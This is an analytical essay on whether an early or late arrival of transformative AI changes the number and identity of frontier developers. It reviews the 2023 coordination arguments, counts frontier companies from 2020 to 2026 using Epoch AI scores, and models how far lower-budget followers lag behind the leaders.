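# Who would build transformative AI, and how many developers there would be, if it comes soon or late

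## The question and the argument for short timelines

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters disagree about whether someone will build it within a few years or only after several decades. Most discussion of the date concerns preparation, since a later date gives researchers and governments more time to make such systems safe. But the date may also affect who builds them. Transformative AI that arrives in 2027 will very probably come from one of a few companies that already lead the field, while if it arrives in 2045 it could come from a firm or state programme that doesn't exist yet. Some people who study AI risk think an early arrival would be safer, because a few known companies can agree to be cautious. Others reply that those companies are already racing each other hard, and doubt that they would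 be cautious.

*Timelines* means the time left until transformative AI arrives. Writers disagree about where short timelines end and long ones begin, so dates are more useful. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it, which could take years or, on some accounts, days. A *frontier developer* is an organisation whose best model is the most capable in the world or trails it by no more than a few months, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Companies that are frontier developers today are *incumbents*, while companies or state projects that could become frontier developers are *entrants*. All of them train their models on large numbers of specialised chips, and *compute* is the computing power these chips supply.

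### OpenAI's statement of February 2023

In February 2023, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Altman wrote that AGI could come soon or late, and that the takeoff could then be slow or fast. He said "many of us" thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of these four combinations. Shorter timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and more likely to bring a slow takeoff, because there would be less of a compute overhang. A slow takeoff would give people more time to work out by experiment how to make AI safe, and to adapt to it.

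A compute overhang is existing computing power that developers have not yet used for AI. If a new method or a sudden increase in funding lets them use it all at once, capabilities can increase suddenly rather than step by step.

In the body of the essay, OpenAI expected that AGI projects would need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. It also cited a clause in its Charter about assisting other organisations instead of racing them in the late stages of development. In the footnote, Altman called it lucky that AGI would probably take huge amounts of compute, since the world would then know who was working on it. He did not explain why an early date would make such agreements easier.

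### The fuller case on LessWrong

Later that year, two writers on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, offered an explanation in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023). They acknowledged that it was guesswork. Neither worked at OpenAI or had contact with its leadership, but they hoped to write something Altman could recognise as his own reasoning.

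They began from the field as it stood in mid-2023, when only a handful of laboratories, all Western, worked at the frontier. Most acknowledged that AI carried risks and openly supported work on safety. Because training took so much compute, outsiders could see who was doing it. Each of these facts would make an agreement easier, because few parties would have to consent, they operate under broadly similar governments, they already accept the reason for slowing down, and none could easily cheat in secret.

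On this account, the advantages shrink over time. Stronger commercial incentives and lower barriers to entry bring in new companies. Laboratories that now trail catch up, and new ones split off from existing ones, as when a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Chinese developers may reach the frontier, and the two writers expected agreement between China and the West to be harder than among Western companies, for cultural and geopolitical reasons. Over a long enough period, even the visibility could disappear if training no longer took so much compute.

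An earlier post, *Are short timelines actually bad?* (2023), made the point about China more bluntly. It argued that China might have been a bigger player if the boom in language models had come ten years later, and that global coordination is a lot harder than domestic coordination. The post also called it lucky that the dominant companies respected safety as much as they did. Careful leaders might also set a standard. For example, OpenAI's hesitation before releasing GPT-4 could make it easier to shame a more reckless rival.

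The LessWrong reconstruction depends only partly on how many developers there would be and who they are. Its larger claim is that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. During takeoff, safety researchers could experiment on very powerful systems instead of theorising about them. Regulators, who tend to respond to things that already exist, would have real systems to respond to, and the public would learn what the systems can do by using them. If all this is right, it can make sense to trade some months before AGI for more months during takeoff.

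Neither writer fully accepted the conclusion. They also granted that if takeoff were equally slow either way, long timelines would be safer, because the world would have as much time during takeoff and more time before it. On their account, then, an early date helps only if it makes takeoff slower. It might do so in two ways, through less overhang and through easy agreement among a few developers.

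Dario Amodei, who heads the incumbent developer Anthropic, has since come to agree with the two writers of 2023 that extra time is most valuable late. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world; studying their risks was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His view should be read knowing that Anthropic would have lost a good deal by stopping earlier.

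### Doubts about a slow takeoff

Readers disputed the part about compute almost at once. In a LessWrong discussion of Altman's essay, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), one commenter observed that companies could still greatly increase their use of compute, so a very early AGI would arrive with a large overhang already in place. Another took Altman to mean that if work on AGI stopped for ten years, chips would improve so much that the system might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop, within reach of small projects.

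The exchange brought out a distinction that the grid of four futures does not show. AGI might be ten years away because the problem is hard and takes ten years of continuous research, or because everyone stops for ten years and then builds it quickly. Unused compute accumulates if everyone stops, but if research continues, developers may use compute as it becomes available, and the overhang argument then gives little reason to hurry. Even a pause need not produce an overhang. A commenter on the LessWrong reconstruction pointed out that chip manufacturing depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few governments could slow chip production too.

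Altman's plans to expand chip production made the argument look weaker, because more chips mean more compute, and he had named a surplus of compute as a reason for going early. *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) contrasted these plans with his essay from the year before.

A more basic objection, made in the first reply to the reconstruction, was that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, and that companies can do little more than bring AGI forward somewhat. Another participant conceded this. A company that follows the argument therefore certainly gives up time before AGI, but gets a slower takeoff only if the theory about overhang and coordination is correct.

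Another commenter thought the gamble worth taking and gave rough odds for two worlds, assumed to be equally likely. In the first, takeoff can be fast and alignment, the task of making AI pursue what people intend, is hard. Humanity's chance of survival there is 1 per cent if companies hold back and zero if they accelerate. In the second, overhangs matter a great deal and alignment is only tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5 per cent to 50. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25 per cent with acceleration and 3 per cent with restraint. On these figures, acceleration is the better choice as long as the second world has a probability above 1 in 46, or about 2 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on the guess that acceleration multiplies the chance of survival by ten in the second world, for which the commenter gave no evidence.

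Later work has also questioned whether short timelines make a slow takeoff likelier. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, published by the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, compares scenarios by the year in which AI fully automates AI research and development. If that happens only by the end of 2045, Forethought expects a slower takeoff than if it happens earlier, which reverses the 2023 claim. It also expects China and the United States to be about equally likely to lead. If Forethought is right, long timelines allow more time both before and during takeoff, and any remaining case for an early date has to rest on who the developers are and how many there are.

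### Doubts about the developers

A slow takeoff makes a small number of developers less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a note for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought a slow takeoff more likely to end with many powerful actors, partly because competitors would have time to catch up. The two LessWrong writers accepted that a slow takeoff probably involves more actors and a wider spread of powerful models. They answered that short timelines partly offset this by making it more likely that the leaders are still the current top companies in the West.

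Others doubted that the few leading developers of 2023 were behaving like parties to a future agreement. One participant in the thread under *Are short timelines actually bad?* preferred long timelines with a fast takeoff, the opposite corner of Altman's grid. They thought much of the danger came from commercial pressure to release unsafe models, which would last longer in a slow takeoff. A second participant replied that the point about China seemed important if the alternative to an early AGI was one thirty years away, but much less so if it was ten years away. The first agreed, and added that American companies led China by several years, far more than they led one another, so the race to worry about was the one among the companies. These were informal judgements from early 2023, and the lead over China would need to be measured again. But the reasoning does not depend on the exact size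 of that lead, since a small group of developers with small gaps between them may race harder than a large group with one clear leader.

A commenter on Altman's essay allowed that short timelines could in principle be good for coordination, and recalled hearing the idea years earlier from someone who did not run a large AI company. But the commenter argued that releasing ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and made coordination worse, and that the profit motive made the argument look like a justification after the fact. Another reader noted in OpenAI's defence that its GPT-4 paper described delaying that model's release to avoid speeding up the field. Altman's claim about coordination could still be true if his motive were self-serving, but such a motive would weaken the assumption that incumbents will use their small number to slow down.

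OpenAI now gives more weight to the dangers of having only a small number of developers. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, described two possible futures, one in which a small group of companies holds power and one in which power is spread among people. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credited competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, and also proposed shared safety standards. Amodei wrote that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, so the 2023 figure of a handful may already be out of date.

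### Four links

With takeoff set aside, the argument about developers breaks into four links:

1. Later arrival means more developers, and different ones.
2. Fewer developers agree more easily.
3. Fewer developers race less.
4. Today's leaders are more careful than those who would replace them.

Whether the number of developers grows with time depends on the cost of building a leading model, the cost of catching up, and the *diffusion lag*, which is the time between a model first reaching a capability and others being able to build or download its equal. They can download one if somebody releases an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. If costs rise faster than revenues, there could be fewer companies at the frontier in the future than there are now.

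How easily developers can agree and how intensely they race are separate questions, although discussions in 2023 often treated them as one. Agreement matters here if it leads to a *common rule*, which is a limit on speed or a duty of care that binds every frontier developer at once. *Race intensity* is how much a developer gains by moving faster than its rivals, and so how much safety it is tempted to give up while no such rule exists. Two companies a few weeks apart might race more intensely than ten companies with wide gaps between them, yet find it easier to agree on a common rule.

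Whether today's leaders are more cautious than their successors would be depends on who the developers are, and the answer could go either way regardless of how many there are. The reconstruction called it "at least plausible" that the laboratories of 2023 were unusually cautious. A footnote added that this might not hold if awareness and understanding of the risks grew dramatically, which would presumably make later entrants more careful too.

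The links do not all have to hold, but waiting must change which companies are at the frontier or how many there are. Otherwise, the other three links have no bearing on the date. If waiting does change the field, any one of those three gives some reason to prefer an early arrival, but that reason must outweigh the loss of preparation time. *Are short timelines actually bad?* took that loss seriously because safety results build on earlier results and, by one estimate, the number of technical safety researchers was then growing by 28 per cent a year. It tentatively agreed with Altman about the safest quadrant but still favoured slowing AI progress in 2023.

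## Counting the frontier developers, 2020 to 2026

The number of frontier companies depends on how far a company's best model may trail the leading one and still count. In mid-2026 there were two by a strict limit and eight by a looser one. A threshold based on computing power would include a Saudi oil company and exclude DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers.

### Counting by capability

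The research group Epoch AI scores models from 2023 onwards on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). A score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and a ten-point gap should represent the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale.

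The table uses the scores Epoch AI published in mid-2026. It counts each developer whose best model was within 5 or 10 points of the leading model on the date given. The counts are minimums because Epoch doesn't score models with fewer than four benchmark results.

| Date | Leading model and score | Developers within 5 points | Developers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | No scores | – | – |
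| End of 2023 | GPT-4, 125.8 | 1: OpenAI | 5: also Anthropic, Google, Mistral, 01.AI |
| End of 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.7 | 2: OpenAI, Google | 7: also Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.3 | 2: OpenAI, Anthropic | 8: also Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot |

Mistral is French, xAI is Elon Musk's company, and 01.AI, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are Chinese. The row for 2020 is empty because Epoch AI has extended the index back only to December 2021. Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

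The strict column is sensitive to small differences. Anthropic missed being counted by a tenth of a point at the end of 2025, and Google missed by just over one point in June 2026, so "two or three" is a fairer count for both dates.

The looser column has a different problem, because ten points did not always represent the same amount of time. Epoch AI found that the leading score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024, and put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Ten points therefore meant about fifteen months in 2023 and less than nine months in 2026. Counting by time avoids this. On Epoch AI's scores, the number of developers whose best model at least equaled the leader's from nine months earlier was one at the end of 2023, seven at the end of 2025 and eight in June 2026. With a limit of four months, the counts on those dates were one, two and two.

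Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, has an index for the autumn of 2026, though it uses a different scale. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. A month later, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google had taken the lead with Gemini 4 Carbon and then lost it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65. The strict count for late 2026 is therefore still two or three developers, depending on the week.

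The October edition is also a reason to distrust the looser count. It was the first in which most of the index, 60 per cent, came from tests with private questions or held-out answers. With that change, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. Some of the increase may only reflect harder tests. But Epoch has seen some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks. Most of the Chinese developers in the table publish their weights, so they may be further behind than their scores suggest.

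### What other yardsticks would change

A count based on user preferences would be more favourable to the followers. Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote, ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess. In the last week of November 2026, Google held the first three places in its overall ranking, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the next six, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI had no model in the top ten. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, ranked 22nd but trailed the leader by only 39 points. By the Elo formula, a voter would prefer the leader in only about 56 per cent of direct comparisons. These votes reflect taste in everyday use and are weak evidence of who could automate AI research.

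Regulators have tended to count by training compute because they can set a threshold before anyone tests the model. Compute is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above that threshold, from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Inflection, ByteDance, Z.ai, Huawei and the oil company Saudi Aramco.

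This yardstick would add several companies to the table that never came close to the best score, and drop two that came fairly close. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro of April 2026 took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 only 5.8 × 10^24. Many of the estimates are also rough. When Epoch infers compute from benchmark results, it is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the mid-2025 list gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while Epoch's later data give 3.8 × 10^26, about six times as much.

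A fixed threshold also guarantees that the count grows, because training runs keep getting larger and no model ever leaves the list. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected total computing power for AI, divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above various thresholds. Their median forecast for models above 10^25 FLOP rises from 23 at the end of 2024 to 165 at the end of 2028. But when the threshold moves with the frontier, including only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run, their forecast is flat at 14 to 16 new models a year. The historical counts by this measure were 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, with no clear trend.

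Those are counts of models, and one company may release several, so they are an upper limit on the number of developers. For 2020, where the ECI score is missing, the same work offers the best substitute. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 46 per cent of all the compute used to train that year's notable models, and the rest was enough for at most one other run of its size. In 2022 the largest model, Google's Minerva, took 15 per cent, so six developers could in principle each have trained a model that size.

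Kumar and Manning's forecast shouldn't count as independent evidence that the field will widen, because they chose the likely share of the largest model based on their expectation that more developers would train at the largest scale. They cited three newcomers in support, xAI, Inflection and Mistral, but by June 2026 only xAI was still within ten points of the best score.

The last and narrowest measure counts only developers that have held the top score on the ECI. Seventeen models led between GPT-4 and June 2026, and by Epoch's scores all came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI notes that every leader since 2023 has been American. This measure would give one developer for 2023 and three for the whole period since.

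However, a lead can be very small. In June 2026, Epoch placed Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, the news site ProPakistani reported. Epoch refits all scores when new results arrive, and in its later data GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points. Epoch seems to define the frontier a little more broadly, since its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power of five top developers.

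### Who led, who caught up and who fell back

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it at the end of February 2024. No later model has led for as long as 100 days, and the typical lead has lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI regained first place that spring, lost it to Anthropic in June and took it back in September with its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Google led for the first time in March 2025, and again that November. The record has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4, according to Globaia, a website that presents Epoch's data to the public.

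Other companies have moved closer to the frontier and then fallen further behind within a year or two. The next table uses Epoch's scores to show how many points behind the best model each one was when it came out.

| Developer | Points behind the best model at release |
|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024: 1.0; Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025: 11.9; Muse Spark, April 2026: 3.3 |
| Mistral | Large 2, July 2024: 2.5; Medium 3, May 2025: 11.8 |
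| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025: 3.7; Grok 4.20, February 2026: 1.6; Grok 4.3 Beta, April 2026: 9.0 |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025: 3.0; V3.2, December 2025: 6.8; V4-Pro, April 2026: 11.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025: 4.4; Kimi K2.6, April 2026: 6.5 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6, September 2025: 9.0; GLM-5.2, June 2026: 8.6 |

xAI was the fastest. Musk announced the company in July 2023, and nineteen months later it was less than four points from the top. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was also the first model to take more than 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek got slightly closer in January 2025 with about a hundredth of Grok 3's compute, but then drifted away. Its last figure looks worse than it should, because V4-Pro came out one day after GPT-5.5 Pro; measured against the previous leader, it was 8.2 points behind. Z.ai and Moonshot have kept pace with a moving frontier, which is an achievement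 when the leader gains 14 points a year, but neither has closed the gap.

Xiaomi, the phone maker, started later and is further behind the frontier. Its models ranked 25th and 28th on Arena's web design leaderboard in mid-November 2026, when, by IT之家's count, Chinese developers held eight of the top thirty places. On SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, its better model scored 36 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 74, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). That ranking includes at least eleven Chinese developers, from Moonshot, which scored 61, to companies such as the food-delivery firm Meituan, so there are many Chinese developers but only a few near the frontier.

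A large company that falls behind can recover, as Meta did. It was one point behind with Llama 3.1 and nearly twelve points behind with Llama 4. A year later it was close again with Muse Spark, and in September 2026 Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among developers, ahead of Google.

Smaller companies have found it harder to come back. Inflection trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff, and the remaining company turned to business customers. 01.AI, which appears in the table for 2023, stopped training the largest models. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said in early 2025 that only big technology companies could afford to continue. Mistral still trains its own models but no longer competes for the top score. xAI stayed in the field but lost its independence in February 2026, when SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought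 it. Arena now lists its models under the name SpaceXAI.

### Where the entrants came from

Some entrants, like Anthropic, began when senior people left an incumbent. Musk helped found OpenAI before he started xAI. Inflection's Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta. The most recent example is Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati set up in 2025 after leaving OpenAI, where she was chief technology officer. One of its smaller models ranked 28th on Arena's web-design leaderboard in late November 2026.

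Others entered from another business and used its money to fund their AI work. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are internet companies, Nvidia and Huawei make chips, and Xiaomi sells phones and cars. Moonshot and Z.ai fit neither description well, since both have roots in Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The difference matters for an agreement among developers. People who leave an incumbent usually know their rivals, and may have left over a dispute about safety or direction. That could make them more careful, or less willing to trust their old employer. A hedge fund or a phone maker has no such history and can abandon AI without closing down. Anthropic is the only entrant of either kind to have taken the lead since GPT-4.

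### State-backed projects

None of the eight developers in June 2026 is a state project. The closest is Z.ai, a commercial company that has raised money from investment funds owned by Chinese cities.

The United Arab Emirates began by training its own models. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 180B in September 2023, with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Saudi Aramco's Metabrain passed 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch lists it because of its size and amount of training data, not any test result. Gulf investment has since gone more to data centres. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025 largely to build them, and in the same month the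 Emirati company G42 announced a large site in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as a customer. Renting out computing power in this way strengthens existing developers without adding a new one.

South Korea has been stricter about what counts as a national model. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build models from scratch, with about 530 billion won (390 million dollars) of support, and planned to eliminate the weaker teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, after a dispute over a component that Naver had taken from Alibaba's Qwen model.

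In March 2024, India approved about 1.25 billion dollars of AI spending over five years, much of it for cheap access to chips. Sarvam, the first start-up the government selected to build a national model, first released a model adapted from one of Mistral's, then presented its own, with 105 billion parameters, in February 2026. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Anthropic would spend India's five-year budget in less than two weeks.

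Since 2024, Japan's GENIAC programme has paid part of the computing costs of companies that train models. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported plans for a much larger effort of about 1 trillion yen over five years. The European Union has put most of its money into infrastructure. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a fund of 20 billion euros for a few very large computing centres, while OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that trains open models in European languages, had a budget of only 37 million euros.

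The US government mainly works with the established AI developers. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to combine its national laboratories' supercomputers and data into one AI platform for science. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed up as partners.

### Has the front grown, or only the group behind it?

The group at the very front has hardly grown since 2024. By the strict count, it went from one company in 2023 to two or three, and the same three (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) have traded the lead since. OpenAI and Google were already leading developers in 2020, and Anthropic was founded in 2021. On this evidence, more time has not brought unfamiliar companies to the front.

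The group just behind the frontier has grown, and its membership has changed. Of the five developers within ten points in 2023, Mistral and 01.AI had dropped out by June 2026, while Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot had joined. Link 1 predicts more developers and different ones, but this change has happened in the group behind the frontier, not at the frontier itself. It also explains why people spoke of a handful of laboratories in 2023, while Amodei now writes of a sizable number of actors. Both are right if Amodei includes companies that are most of a year behind.

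Whether to count the companies behind the leaders depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts a few weeks, a company nine months behind will not affect the outcome, and the number that matters is still two or three. If it lasts several years, each of the eight could reach dangerous capabilities before it ends, and an agreement that leaves them out would not hold for long. The 2023 argument was that a slow takeoff is preferable, so the larger number applies to it.

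Investment in AI also rose enormously after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and most of the new developers followed that increase. A longer wait with less investment might have produced fewer new developers, and we can't separate the effect of time from the effect of investment using this record. It contains only one new leader in six years, which is too little evidence to say who would be leading in 2045.

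## The cost of leading and the cost of following

Building the world's most advanced model gets more expensive every year, while matching last year's best model gets cheaper. People who expect few developers tend to cite the rising cost, and those who expect many tend to cite the falling one. The number of developers depends on how the two trends combine.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attributed the falling cost of reaching a given level of AI performance to chips that do more computation per dollar and algorithms that need less computation. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and 5 dollars by 2021. Training GPT-3 cost at least 4.6 million dollars in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match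 it for a tenth of the price. But by then OpenAI was close to releasing GPT-4, which cost many times more than GPT-3.

### What it costs to lead

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of chips and energy for the final training runs of 41 models, each among the ten largest by compute when it came out. For chips, it counted only the value they lost during training. On this measure, costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). GPT-4 was the most expensive at 40 million dollars. Buying its chips would have cost about 800 million dollars, which is closer to what a newcomer would have to spend if it couldn't rent chips. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost about a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

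More recent estimates of growth are higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold. Costs grow more slowly mostly because chips' performance per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023. The cost of the most expensive known run has risen less steeply, roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Epoch's estimates as charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. However, leading developers now disclose little about their training, so there may be costlier runs that outsiders cannot estimate. The largest run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

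Some of the growth in compute came from longer training runs, but runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects that in about 2027 runs will reach nine months, the length beyond which they stop making economic sense. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the hardware cost of the leading computing clusters rose only 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, partly because each run used the same machines for longer. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to buy or rent more chips at once to keep compute growing at the same pace.

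The final training run is also a small part of what developers spend on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had published accounts when they listed their shares. OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on R&D compute in 2024, and only 9.6 per cent of it went on the final runs of released models. The shares were 22.6 per cent of 141 million dollars at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent of 216 million at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. That range now looks low for a company that wants to stay at the frontier, though it covered single models rather than a whole research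 programme.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, adds to the cost. It uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training because the model must first generate its attempts. Developers must also build the environments in which it practises. Staff are expensive too. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely, including GPT-4, pay for researchers and engineers made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total cost, counting equity.

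Company accounts are a better guide to the cost of staying in front. Anthropic spent 8.95 billion dollars on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27 per cent of that went on serving customers, and at least 5.93 billion dollars went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. To match that 5.93 billion, a company would need to spend almost 12 billion dollars a year, many times the price of any known training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that total compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

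Building the data centres takes much more money than these budgets. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about 38 billion dollars up front and takes about two years to build. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly 700 billion dollars in AI this year, and in May Epoch AI estimated total AI capital spending at close to a trillion dollars a year.

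Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI, so a rich newcomer could in principle enter the field by renting some of it. The newcomer would need to plan ahead or pay extra. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and when demand exceeded its supply in the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of capacity at short notice for much more than its usual rates, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

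### What it costs to match an older model

Researchers broadly agree on how fast chips get cheaper, but not on how fast algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level fell about threefold a year. In December 2025, Epoch estimated about sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, estimated 16- to 60-fold a year for catch-up, the fall in compute needed to match an existing model.

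The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things. A follower can copy methods that others spent years finding, so its costs fall faster than those of the developer that found them. The rate also depends on the size of the training run, because some innovations save proportionally more compute in large runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as an example. No single rate will therefore fit both OpenAI and a small laboratory. If chips' performance per dollar also improves by 49 per cent a year, the cost of a fixed capability falls about fourfold a year on the lowest estimate and about ninetyfold on the highest.

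### How far behind a smaller budget leaves a developer

A simple calculation combines the two trends. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the leader's spending grows g-fold a year and the cost of any given capability falls f-fold a year. The leader's *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, then grows gf-fold a year. A follower that always spends a fraction b of the leader's budget has b times its effective compute, and so has what the leader had some years earlier. If that lag is L years, then (gf)^L = 1/b, which gives:

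L = ln(1/b) / ln(gf)

If g = 2.4 and f = 3, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget lags by 2.30 / 1.97, or about 1.2 years. The table repeats the calculation with Epoch's newer figure for spending growth and the disputed estimates of algorithmic progress, each multiplied by 1.49 to account for cheaper chips.

| Growth in the leader's spending (g) | Yearly fall in the cost of a capability (f) | Lag with a tenth of the budget | Lag with a hundredth | Lag added each year if the follower's budget stays fixed |
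|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 3 | 14 months | 28 months | 5 months |
| 3.5 | 4.2 (algorithms 2.8) | 10 months | 21 months | 6 months |
| 3.5 | 8.9 (algorithms 6) | 8 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 3.5 | 24 (algorithms 16) | 6 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 3.5 | 89 (algorithms 60) | 5 months | 10 months | 3 months |

The formula does not include the date, so a developer that keeps spending a tenth of what the leader spends will be just as far behind in 2045 as in 2027, as long as the growth rates hold. Falling costs do not narrow the gap, because the leader benefits from them too.

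A developer with a fixed budget falls further behind because its budget shrinks every year as a fraction of the leader's. Its models still improve. With g = 2.4 and f = 3, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could match any given model of the leader's about two years after release, but by then the leader would have a better one.

If the leaders' spending stops growing and a follower keeps spending a tenth as much, its lag grows from 1.2 years to 2.1, because the frontier then advances only through better chips and algorithms. But a follower whose budget kept growing 2.4-fold a year would match the leaders' spending in 2.6 years, and more organisations could afford comparable budgets each year after that.

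All of this assumes that effective compute alone determines capability, that everyone gets better chips and algorithms at the same time, that growth rates stay constant, and that followers cannot use the leaders' models. Real developers break every one of these assumptions. Z.ai's research compute in the year to June 2025 cost about a twenty-third of what OpenAI's had cost in 2024. With g = 3.5 and f = 4.2, the formula predicts that Z.ai would be 14 months behind. But its GLM-4.6 of September 2025 trailed the best model by nine points on Epoch's index, or about eight months at the usual rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a similar lag in October 2026, of six to seven months, for open-weight models in cyber capabilities. The formula gives eight months if f is about 38, which is within MIRI's range after allowing for cheaper chips. Z.ai's score may also overstate its model's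 capability, for the reasons that make benchmark results for Chinese models hard to trust.

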